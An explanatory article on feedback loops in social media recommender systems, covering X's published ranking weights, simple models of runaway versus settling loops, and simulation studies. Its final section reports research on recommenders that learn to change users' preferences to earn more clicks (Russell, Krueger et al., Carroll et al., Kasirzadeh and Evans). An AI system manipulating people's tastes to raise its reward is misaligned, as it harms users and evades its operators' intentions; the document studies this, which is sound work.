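# Do the algorithms behind social media feeds need special training and oversight to prevent runaway effects?

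## How does a social media feed choose what to show, and what is the worry?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that appears when someone opens Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). There is far more material than anyone could look at, so each platform uses software called a recommender system to select and order what each user sees. This software relies on machine learning, which means it finds patterns in records of what users did before. Those patterns, rather than rules written by engineers, largely determine the order.

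According to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, feeds in the 2000s held posts from the accounts a user had subscribed to, and at first neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for resharing someone else's post. Resharing later let posts go viral, spreading from person to person well beyond the author's followers. Platforms then added ranking by software, which Twitter introduced in 2016. The older arrangement survives as the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, rather than ranking them by predicted engagement. It is the obvious comparison for a ranked feed, though posts can still go viral in it because followed accounts reshare them.

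### Inside a working feed

X offers the best view of a present-day system because it is the only major network that has published parts of its ranking code. The researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, from early 2026, were unimpressed with the code available at the time, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted". A much fuller release followed on 13 August 2026. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, quotes X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, as saying that it contains the central code that fetches posts and orders them for a particular user. The release also includes the filters for material that may break X's rules. The details below come mostly from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab that explains the code.

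Each time a user requests the "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. A component named Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters then remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Meta describes Facebook's Feed as a similar mix of posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't.

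Next, Phoenix cuts millions of possible posts down to a small set, and a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, predicts how the user would respond to each one. X describes the model as based on Grok, the language model behind its chatbot, but in the feed it produces probabilities rather than text. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, watch it for a long time, mute its author, or report it, among other actions.

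Engagement means recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, replying and sharing. Companies care more about revenue and returning users than about any single like. But as the Knight essay explains, nobody has a good way to connect those goals to the choice of one post for one person at one moment, whereas the person's reaction to that post is available immediately. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy for the larger goals.

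The quantity that engineers train a recommender system to predict or raise is its training target, and platforms have picked different ones. YouTube went for clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then moved to expected watch time. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments. (Targets other than engagement have a section of their own below.)

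### The score

To compare posts, the system has to boil each list of probabilities down to one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action.

An invented example shows how the weights affect the ranking. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and nothing else counts. A pleasant post with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A more provocative post with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so it is shown first. The imaginary company favours provocation here without having chosen to, because it counts a reply as ten likes and provoking people is one way to get replies.

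These are the main weights in X's August release, as Antipov lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Following an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
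| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like, the same ratio as in the invented example. With X's weights, the two posts would score 0.10 and 0.175. The provocative post would still rank higher if it came from an account the user doesn't follow, in which case X would multiply its score by 0.75.

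The negative weights can overturn that result. The provocative post leads by 0.075, and it would lose that lead if the chance of a tap on "not interested" were about 0.0017 higher, or one more viewer in roughly 580. Whether X's formula favours provocation therefore depends not only on the weights but also on how people respond and how well the model predicts their responses. There is some evidence that X's ranking does favour it. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports a study of 715 American users, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that the ranking tends to promote posts that provoke anger, and that reactions, especially replies, make such posts more visible. The feeds studied date from before the August release, so these exact weights may not have been in force.

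The weights in X's code multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports. X added this correction the next day, after some readers of the code concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

### After the score

X also adjusts the order that the scores produce. It reduces the score of each further post by the same author, halving it at each step down to a floor of a quarter, and then moves similar posts apart. Posts less than a day old that have few views and come from accounts with up to 1,000 followers can get a place around fifteenth or sixteenth in the feed. This is a form of exploration, which means showing some items in order to learn about them, even though they are not predicted to do best.

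In the last step, the platform logs what the user did with the posts on the screen, and engineers retrain the model on that log. The training data therefore consist largely of responses to posts that an earlier version of the system picked. X explicitly limits negative reactions in this way. A report affects ranking only if the post had appeared in that person's home feed, so mass reports from people who found the post through a link in a group chat should not have the same effect as reports from people who saw it in their feeds.

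The weights change too. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply that the author then answered was worth 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who goes through every release with the help of an AI model, describes more recent changes. By early December 2026, the penalty for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, in at least four steps, and the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Because the weight of a like rose proportionally more, the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79.

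X has also been building labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post labeled as reply bait is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that this is in effect. The labels make sense because people write posts to suit the formula. For example, the Knight essay cites evidence that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts got more attention.

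### What people fear, in four parts

A feed's recommendations shape users' behaviour, and that behaviour shapes later recommendations. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe how it could go wrong. A user engages more with some kinds of post than with others, perhaps angrier ones or those from their own political side, so the recommender shows more of them. The user's beliefs and tastes then drift towards what the feed shows, which makes the user even more selective, and the cycle repeats.

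People commonly call the result a rabbit hole, meaning a run of recommendations that narrows to one theme or grows more extreme as the user responds. The phrase comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, and since at least the mid-1990s people have used it to describe their own wandering online, without a recommender.

"Feeds need special training and oversight to prevent runaway effects" is really four statements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

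1. The feedback loop exists.
2. It runs away, so that each round enlarges the departure from the starting point.
3. The result is harmful.
4. Different training, or oversight, would prevent it.

For the feedback loop to exist, what people engage with has to affect what the feed shows, what the feed shows has to affect what they think, and what they think has to affect what they engage with. Stray and colleagues point out that a recommender's design governs only the first of these links. That link is hardly in doubt, since recommenders are built to respond to users. The other two depend on human psychology and on everything else in people's lives, so a study can show that a feed has narrowed without showing whether anyone's mind changed.

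A feedback loop can settle down. People have only so many hours to scroll, friends and family influence them too, and many systems deliberately mix in variety. How far the process goes before it stops depends on the strength of each link, and the next section gives the mathematics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* includes a simulation in which a platform makes users less likely to see a certain post in their feeds. A 10% cut in that likelihood barely changed how far the post spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures are artefacts of a simplified model, but they show why nobody can convert a change in a post's score directly into a change in its audience. Twitter once multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and the essay warned that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger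 than that.

Evidence that a feed causes harm has to be separate from evidence that it runs away. A feed could spiral into showing only sourdough videos without hurting anyone much. A feed could also do damage without any spiral, by showing a vulnerable person something dreadful once. This matters for the fourth statement, because there could be a case for regulating feeds even if runaway loops turned out to be rare. That case would rest on harms that occur without a loop, and the remedies might be different.

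Engineers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the logged behaviour. One proposed remedy, "special" training, would aim the system at something else, such as what users say they value. Here the term also covers changing the weights in the score, although a company can do that without retraining anything.

"Oversight" means that people outside the team running the feed, such as regulators, courts, or researchers with access to data, can find out what the feed does and require changes. X has given outsiders some of this information by releasing its code. In the statement that Social Media Today quotes, X says it wants people to be able to judge for themselves whether the system is fair, and it is testing a tool that lists the labels limiting an account's visibility. Coleman has promised to listen to criticism, but nothing in the release obliges X to act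 on it.

Many people hold some version of the claim. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, cites Steven Roberts of Monash University, who says that feeds too often favour provocative and extreme content because outrage brings engagement and engagement brings profit. It also cites research by the men's health charity Movember that describes young men going from workout videos to violent misogyny whether they wanted it or not. Stray and colleagues are more doubtful. They think that each link of the loop probably exists, but they call the evidence for rabbit holes mixed and the measured effects small or dependent on context. They also quote the political scientist Andrew Guess and his co-authors, who argued in 2018 that much of the public follows too little politics to be in an echo chamber. The Knight essay attributes the problem to the algorithm and the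 users together, rather than to either alone. Other doubts are more about the remedy than the claim. Australia's government has proposed making platforms let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, but Lisa Harrison, who lectures in communication at Flinders University, questions whether many Australians will do so. She points to a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch personalised recommendations off.

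## When does a feedback loop run away, and when does it settle?

Whether a feedback loop runs away or settles depends largely on how people's interest in a topic changes as the topic takes up more of the feed.

Suppose posts about cold-water swimming fill 5% of a user's feed. The user engages with 10% of them and with 8% of everything else. Each time engineers retrain the system, it sets swimming's share of the feed to match its share of engagement in the previous round. Out of 1,000 posts, 50 are about swimming and bring 5 engagements, while the other 950 bring 76. Swimming earned 5 of the 81 engagements, so its share of the feed rises to 6.2%.

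Later rounds are easier to follow in odds, meaning the topic's share divided by the share of everything else. Each retraining multiplies the odds by 10/8, or 1.25:

odds after n rounds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.25ⁿ

Swimming reaches about 33% of the feed after 10 rounds and 82% after 20, and nothing stops it short of 100%. A difference of two percentage points in engagement was enough to cause this runaway loop, even though the user's taste for swimming never changed.

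Now suppose the user gets bored as swimming fills more of the feed, so that its engagement rate is 0.10 − 0.04s, where s is its share of the feed. When swimming fills half the feed, its rate is 8%, the same as for everything else, and its share stops growing. Above half, its rate is below 8% and its share shrinks. The loop settles at 50%, which is still ten times swimming's starting share.

| Retrainings | Share of feed, steady interest | Share of feed, growing boredom |
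|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 33% | 23% |
| 20 | 82% | 41% |
| 30 | 98% | 48% |

For the first few rounds the two loops are almost impossible to tell apart.

A system that simply showed the posts with the highest predicted engagement would run away faster than the one in the example. It would fill the whole feed with swimming at the first retraining, unless something like X's rule for moving similar posts apart prevented it. Exploration, or showing some posts just to learn about them, also keeps one topic from filling the feed, but it doesn't change the direction of the loop. If a tenth of the feed came at random from a pool in which 5% of posts were about swimming, the topic could never pass 90.5%.

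### When seeing something makes people want more of it

Most of the theory concerns preference shifts, which are changes in what users want caused by what the system showed them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues worked out when such shifts reinforce themselves.

They describe a user's interest in an item, or in a whole category of items, by a number that is positive if the user likes it and negative if not. An interest is "degenerate" if its distance from its starting point grows without limit. A weakly degenerate interest may move back toward the start before reaching a new greatest distance, while a strongly degenerate one eventually passes any given distance and stays beyond it.

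The simplest version of the model is a linear rule for an item that the system shows over and over:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Here b is a constant push, and k measures how strongly interest feeds on itself. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially. With k = 0.1 and no constant push, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. (Below −2, it swings between liking and disliking by ever larger amounts, which has no obvious human counterpart.) So in this version, the sign of k determines whether interest runs away or settles, and k is a property of the user. The recommender controls only how often the item is shown, and therefore how fast interest changes.

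Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interests that move partly by chance. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below that threshold. Interest that moved one step up or down at the toss of a coin would meet this condition, so weak degeneracy is not evidence that a feed reinforces anything. Strong degeneracy, which is closer to what people fear, also requires that no step exceeds a fixed size and that, once interest is far from the middle, the average step moves it further out by at least a fixed amount. This last condition assumes reinforcement, so the theorem doesn't establish that people actually respond this way.

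They then simulated a user who sees five items at a time, from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. The more the user likes an item, the likelier a click, and each showing moves the liking by a small step whose direction depends on whether the user clicked. They compared five recommenders:

- A random one.
- An "oracle" with perfect information about the user's current interests, which shows the top five.
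- An "optimal oracle", which shows the items for which interest will grow fastest and so collects the most clicks in the long run. (Whether a real recommender would learn to do this is the subject of the next section.)
- Thompson sampling and UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), two standard methods that learn from clicks while also trying out items with little data behind them.

The optimal oracle drove interests away from their starting point fastest by far, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling and UCB. Random choice was slowest. With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Better prediction sped up the loop here, which suggests that more accurate models won't fix the problem by themselves.

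Exploration mostly slowed the loop, but when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's ranking, interests ran away faster. The noise led it to recommend items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the original top five. Larger amounts of noise slowed the loop. Even choosing items purely at random did not stop it while the pool stayed fixed, because every item was recommended repeatedly.

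A bigger pool helped the methods that explore. UCB benefited most because it shows every new item once before repeating any, and with 10,000 items its loop had still not run away after 5,000 rounds. With the two oracles, the loop ran away faster, because a bigger pool contains more items that reinforce themselves strongly. A pool that kept growing could halt the loop. Growth in proportion to the square root of time was enough for random choice and, apart from a slight upward drift, for UCB. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow at a steady rate, and none of the growth rates tested stopped the oracles. Growth can help because a system can limit how often any one item appears if the pool grows fast enough, whereas in a fixed pool at least one item has to keep reappearing indefinitely.

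By that standard, how well social media is protected depends on whether the model's items are posts or categories of posts. New posts arrive constantly, and X filters out old ones and any the user has already seen. But a thousand new posts about the same conspiracy theory still belong to one old category. If the items are categories, the protection would have to come from new topics, which arrive much more slowly than new posts.

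In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues from Harvard and Facebook thought this model left out too much of the recommender. It treats items as unrelated, so a user's reaction to one video can't help predict their reaction to the next, whereas real systems depend on connections between items. The team studied matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To get a score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

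The central assumption is that users like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. The size of this gap depends on the curve 2.33 × z × e^(−z²), where z is the score. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then falls, on the reasoning that firm opinions don't shift much further.

Under this assumption, and as long as the items are varied enough, the system stays unchanged only if the user has no preferences at all. With even the slightest preference, the loop runs away, and the preferences that the system infers grow stronger in every round. The increases can become very small, however. At a score of 3, the curve has dropped to about a thousandth of its height at a score of 1. Kalimeris and colleagues did not prove how fast preferences grow, and they list this as an open question.

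In one of their simulations, 1% of 100,000 items stood for problematic content, and the user leaned towards it. The system showed this user more and more of it, even when they cut the problematic share to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones acted as a bridge to them. More suggestible users drifted faster, and slower updates to the user's profile weakened the effect. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes both teams' results as holding "under assumptions of preference drifts". That is fair, since both teams assume that users come to want more of what they already like.

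The same assumption is at work in a barer model from this year. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat recommendation as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and other devices that react to their own effects. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, each recommended post has a position r on the same scale, and a fraction α of the distance between them rubs off:

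next x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

To maximise engagement, the system shows posts with r = 1 to users above 0.5 and posts with r = 0 to everyone else. If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 will be at about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten posts. Each post moves them further apart, towards 1 and 0.

To weaken the loop, De Pasquale and colleagues replace some recommendations with posts from random points on the scale. They write that opinions then fluctuate around intermediate values. Those values can still be fairly extreme. If a fifth of posts are random, the average post shown to a user whose opinion is above 0.5 has a position of 0.9, and the user ends up roughly there. As in the swimming example, exploration makes the loop settle at a less extreme point.

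In simulations of 100 users by De Pasquale and colleagues, more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement. This trade-off depends on the assumption that people engage most with what they agree with, and the researchers acknowledge that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them. If outrage earns the most engagement, the result could reverse, because the system would show people posts from the other side, and under the model's rule for how opinions change, those posts would pull them towards the middle. To show outrage causing polarisation, a modeller has to assume that people's opinions move away from posts that anger them.

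### Loops in which nobody's taste changes

In the swimming example, the loop ran away even though users' tastes stayed fixed, and researchers have found the same in more elaborate settings. In 2018 Allison Chaney and colleagues used simulations to study homogenisation, in which users' behaviour becomes more alike as a system trains on data that its own recommendations have influenced. People can click only on what they see, so an item that the system has shown widely collects more clicks than an equally good one that it hasn't, and the next version of the system shows it even more widely.

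A feedback loop can also act by changing who stays on the platform. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users, 495 from one group and 505 from another. In each round, members of the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation that keeps them on the platform, against 50% for the second. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers resemble the people already present. If each round matches these averages, the first group falls from 49.5% of users to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. The platform's data would show a large change in what users want, even though no individual's preferences had changed.

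*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) brought this kind of model closer to practice by starting from real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It simulated two more years of choices with eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. The main parameter is the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from the recommended list of 20 instead of choosing independently. For independent choices, 40% of the candidates are generally popular items, 40% are things the user has consumed before, and 20% are new to the user.

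The "diversity paradox" in their title refers to an older finding that recommenders seem to broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what users consume as a group. Barlacchi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the end states of their simulations. On Last.fm, users who followed recommendations more often ended up with more varied listening. On Amazon, purchases as a whole became more concentrated. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. For one recommender, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. With that recommender, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

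The results looked different when they followed each simulation over time. Individual variety fell month after month, with every recommender and in both datasets. Heavy use of recommendations gave users more variety at the start but did not prevent the decline. Concentration across all users rose more and more slowly and appeared to be levelling off. One platform can therefore contain both a loop that narrows each person's choices throughout the two years and another that settles.

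I would be careful about blaming the recommender for the individual decline, though.

The decline was similar at every adoption rate, including zero, so much of it probably comes from the rule for independent choices, under which users keep returning to things they have consumed before. Shopping and music also differ from a social feed, where new posts replace old ones within days.

### When people influence each other

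People also respond to their friends, and the usual models of this include forces that hold opinions in place or draw them together. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, each following about 15 others and receiving ten recommended posts per round. Users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignore the rest. Occasionally they unfollow someone they disagree with and follow someone whose recommended post they agree with more.

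Across 1,024 combinations of settings, some of these societies ended in consensus and others split into camps. The recommender mainly affected how they reached those outcomes. Zhao and colleagues compared a system that recommends posts close to the user's own opinion with one that recommends accounts sharing many connections with the user. When people changed their opinions and their connections at comparable rates, opinion-based recommendation tended to sort the network into like-minded groups before opinions had moved far apart, which is the "segregation before polarisation" in the paper's title.

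Societies that segregated first almost always reached consensus in the end if users couldn't repost, but a significant proportion stayed divided if they could, because reposts kept small differences of opinion alive and trapped groups of users in separate clusters. Opinion-based recommendation also reduced polarisation along the way in societies that did reach consensus.

This model cannot produce a rabbit hole of ever more extreme views, because users only average existing opinions, so nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. Polarisation here means that people gather into separate camps. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the pull on opinions in some idealised networks, they got nearly the same answer for random, connection-based and opinion-based recommendation, and the existing distribution of opinions mattered more than the algorithm.

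*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds two features with opposing effects. Users stay partly attached to their initial opinions, which limits how far they can drift, while creators adapt their material to the audience that the recommender gives them, which adds a second loop. A recommender that only tried to match users with creators they agreed with produced clusters of opinion, and the clustering increased with the influence of recommended content on users. Strong clustering can therefore occur even when there is a limit on how far opinions drift.

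### Language models in place of users

All these models represent a person as a formula, but several groups have recently used a language model to simulate the user instead. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) surveys such simulated networks, including one by Rossetti and colleagues in which users write posts, interact and change connections, and others that add recommender systems. In *MIDSim* (2026), a language model also ranks the feed by the quality of posts and how well they match the user's interests. This makes it useful for studying how news spreads, but its ranking does not depend on retraining from clicks, which creates the feedback loop discussed here.

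Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, did include retraining. They used a language model to simulate about 5,000 buyers of office products and about 20,000 buyers of toys and games, with profiles drawn from real Amazon histories. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated buyer chose one item from a list of five, and the recommender then retrained on the choices. They tested two conventional recommenders and two generative ones, which compose a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot composes a sentence.

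Recommendations became narrower in most cases, but less so with the generative systems. Yang and colleagues also measured how much different buyers' lists overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For office products, the overlap after 15 cycles was 0.223 and 0.138 with the conventional systems and 0.108 and 0.064 with the generative ones. For toys, the overlap with one generative system rose from 0.048 to 0.103 by the fourth cycle, which would have looked like a runaway loop if measurement had stopped there, but it then fell back to 0.057.

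Language models can also contaminate the data that a recommender learns from. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested systems in which language models write user profiles, invent extra interactions for training, or choose the recommendations. The profiles were often wrong. In one set of film ratings, the model described many users as film critics, an occupation that did not appear in the data. The researchers then fed the recommendations back into the training data as if users had accepted every one.

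Over five rounds with the film data, the distance between two groups of users in one system's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29, even though the groups liked nearly the same genres. A conventional recommender showed a much weaker trend or none. For 86–92% of users, the past item that most influenced the first system's next choice was one it had recommended itself. When Park and colleagues replaced half of the fed-back items with things people had really consumed, that share fell to 45–65%, and the system's accuracy improved over time instead of declining.

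These simulations add a way for a loop to run away inside the software, with real human behaviour limiting it, but they are weaker evidence about people. Park and colleagues make their simulated users accept everything, which they describe as a stress test, not a realistic condition. Yang and colleagues' simulated buyers can pick the least familiar of the five items, but they cannot turn down all five or close the app. A language model's choices are also an assumption about how people respond, though a richer one than a formula. *Polarization Dynamics* cites evidence that language models reproduce some patterns in human survey answers, but that does not show they can reproduce how someone's tastes change over months of scrolling.

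### How to tell the loops apart

The models differ more in their assumptions about users than in their recommenders. In these models, a feedback loop runs away when a topic keeps its engagement advantage no matter how much of it people see, or when each exposure makes people want more. The loop settles when people lose interest with repetition, stay anchored to their earlier views, or only average the opinions around them. It is therefore useful to measure how people respond to a topic after they have already seen a lot of it.

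Of the teams in this section, only Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on live users. They picked Facebook users for whom more than 25% of recommended videos in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For a random half, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, with about 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw progressively less of this material, as expected, and their overall interaction with content rose by up to 2%. The rise suggests that these users had been shown so much of the material that they engaged less, which fits boredom or distaste better than a growing appetite. But the experiment did not measure tastes, so it cannot show whether they had changed.

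A more direct test would randomly assign users to feeds in which a topic fills, say, 5%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the posts, and compare how often they engage with it. In the swimming example, steady interest would give an engagement rate of 10% in all four groups, while boredom would give 9.8%, 9.2%, 8.0% and 6.8%. Ordinary platform data can't replace this experiment, because people whose feeds are 80% swimming mostly liked swimming already.

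To detect a preference shift, researchers would then have to show all four groups the same mix of posts for a while. If the users who had seen the most swimming now engaged with it more than the others, their interest in it would have grown. If they engaged with it less, the boredom would have lasted. Jiang and colleagues point out that interests are hidden and that studies of real users need a good stand-in for them. Clicks in a personalised feed are a poor one because they reflect what the system chose to show as well as what the user wants.

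A third experiment would keep a random set of users, called a holdout group, on a version of the system that engineers stop retraining. If the holdout group's choices narrowed as quickly as everyone else's, retraining would not be the cause. All these tests would need to run through many retrainings, because the two loops in the table differ by less than a percentage point after three. Assigning whole communities to each condition would be safer than assigning individuals, whose reposts would carry posts from one group's feed into another's.

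## Would a recommender learn to change its users?

A recommender trained only to get the next click can still narrow a feed through the loops described in the last section. One that is also rewarded for later clicks might learn to get more of them by changing what people want, which is more worrying.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the main passage. Broken into steps, it runs roughly like this:

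1. Companies train recommenders to get as many clicks as possible.
2. What people see can change what they want.
3. Some people are more predictable than others, and a system can get more clicks from a predictable person because it knows what to show them. Russell thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
4. A system can therefore gain by making its users more predictable, for instance by making their politics more extreme.
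5. Learning systems find whatever raises their reward, so a recommender will learn to do this even though nobody intended it.

Russell said this was already happening and counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The post's author accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do it, but doubts that current ones can.

The third step should be more precise. Someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing, so the system gains only from people who predictably click. The fifth step matters most, because whether a system can learn to change its users depends on whether its training connects today's recommendation with next month's clicks.

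### Counting later clicks

Suppose a system recommends a video in each of two rounds. If it serves the user's current taste, the chance of a click is 0.6 each time, for a total of 1.2 expected clicks. If it starts with a video that changes the user's taste, the chance is 0.4 in the first round but 0.9 in the second, for a total of 1.3. A system that maximizes only the next click would serve the current taste (0.6 versus 0.4), while one that maximizes clicks over both rounds would start with the taste-changing video (1.3 versus 1.2).

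Many far-sighted systems discount later clicks, multiplying their value by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. Over two rounds, the taste-changing video then scores higher if 0.4 + 0.9γ is more than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which happens when γ is above two-thirds. Its advantage grows with more rounds. If the new taste lasts for ten rounds, its total without a discount is 8.5, compared with 6.0 for the other video.

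Reinforcement learning methods learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, often over a series of steps. But whether a recommender favours the second video depends on how far into the future clicks count towards its reward, not on whether it plans a series of steps. Engineers could train an ordinary predictor to estimate how many clicks each video leads to over both rounds, and it would rank the taste-changing one first.

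The forum post distinguishes between a video that changes a user's preferences and one that only introduces a channel the user would have liked all along. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because both kinds of video can produce the same clicks.

### What happened in simulations

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system acts on an incentive of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is when an algorithm changes the mix of data it later receives. A news recommender judged on its accuracy could improve by predicting better, but also by changing readers' interests or driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it, typically because its training rewards only immediate performance.

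They tested this with a simple game, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect, and the basic learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, because selection favoured behaviour that raised later rewards even though each learner was trained only on the current one.

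Another common method, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without the selection step and with future rewards given no weight (γ = 0). The learner mostly repeated its last move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article raises interest in its topic, and that readers use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, predictions improved faster and readers' interests moved further. The extra movement appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Because the simulation assumed that articles change readers' interests, it can't show that they do, but it does show that a different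 training method can increase the change even when the goal stays the same.

The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own actions. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a ranker for a month and keep the one with the best retention (the share of users who come back). The selection pressure is presumably much weaker, because a team compares a handful of versions instead of repeatedly making new versions from the winners. But these tests can still select for long-term effects that the ranker's own training ignores.

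In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the shifts themselves. They describe a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers that gives every item a value. Their baseline is the "natural" shift, which they define as how preferences would change if the user saw random recommendations.

They then scored each system's recommendations in three ways: by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by those they would have developed under random recommendations. These are the average totals for 1,000 simulated users:

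| System | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also changed users, but less. The system in the last row was trained to optimize all three scores. Its recommendations suited users' original tastes much better, but it got 30% less engagement than the far-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but I doubt that a company selling advertising would agree.

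These users were also simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system could gain by changing them. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so the system could get more reward from them. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's third step, and the experiment shows what a capable system does if that step is true.

Nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices and forecast how they would change. The forecasts ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, but they gave one unpenalised far-sighted system a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. A company relying on such forecasts could pick the better of two systems and still badly underestimate the damage from the worse one.

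*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) demonstrates how a recommender could learn to change its users. Under the paper's definition, a system exploits "user tampering" when it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The simulated system chose 30 posts in a row for each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. "Strong left" users, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

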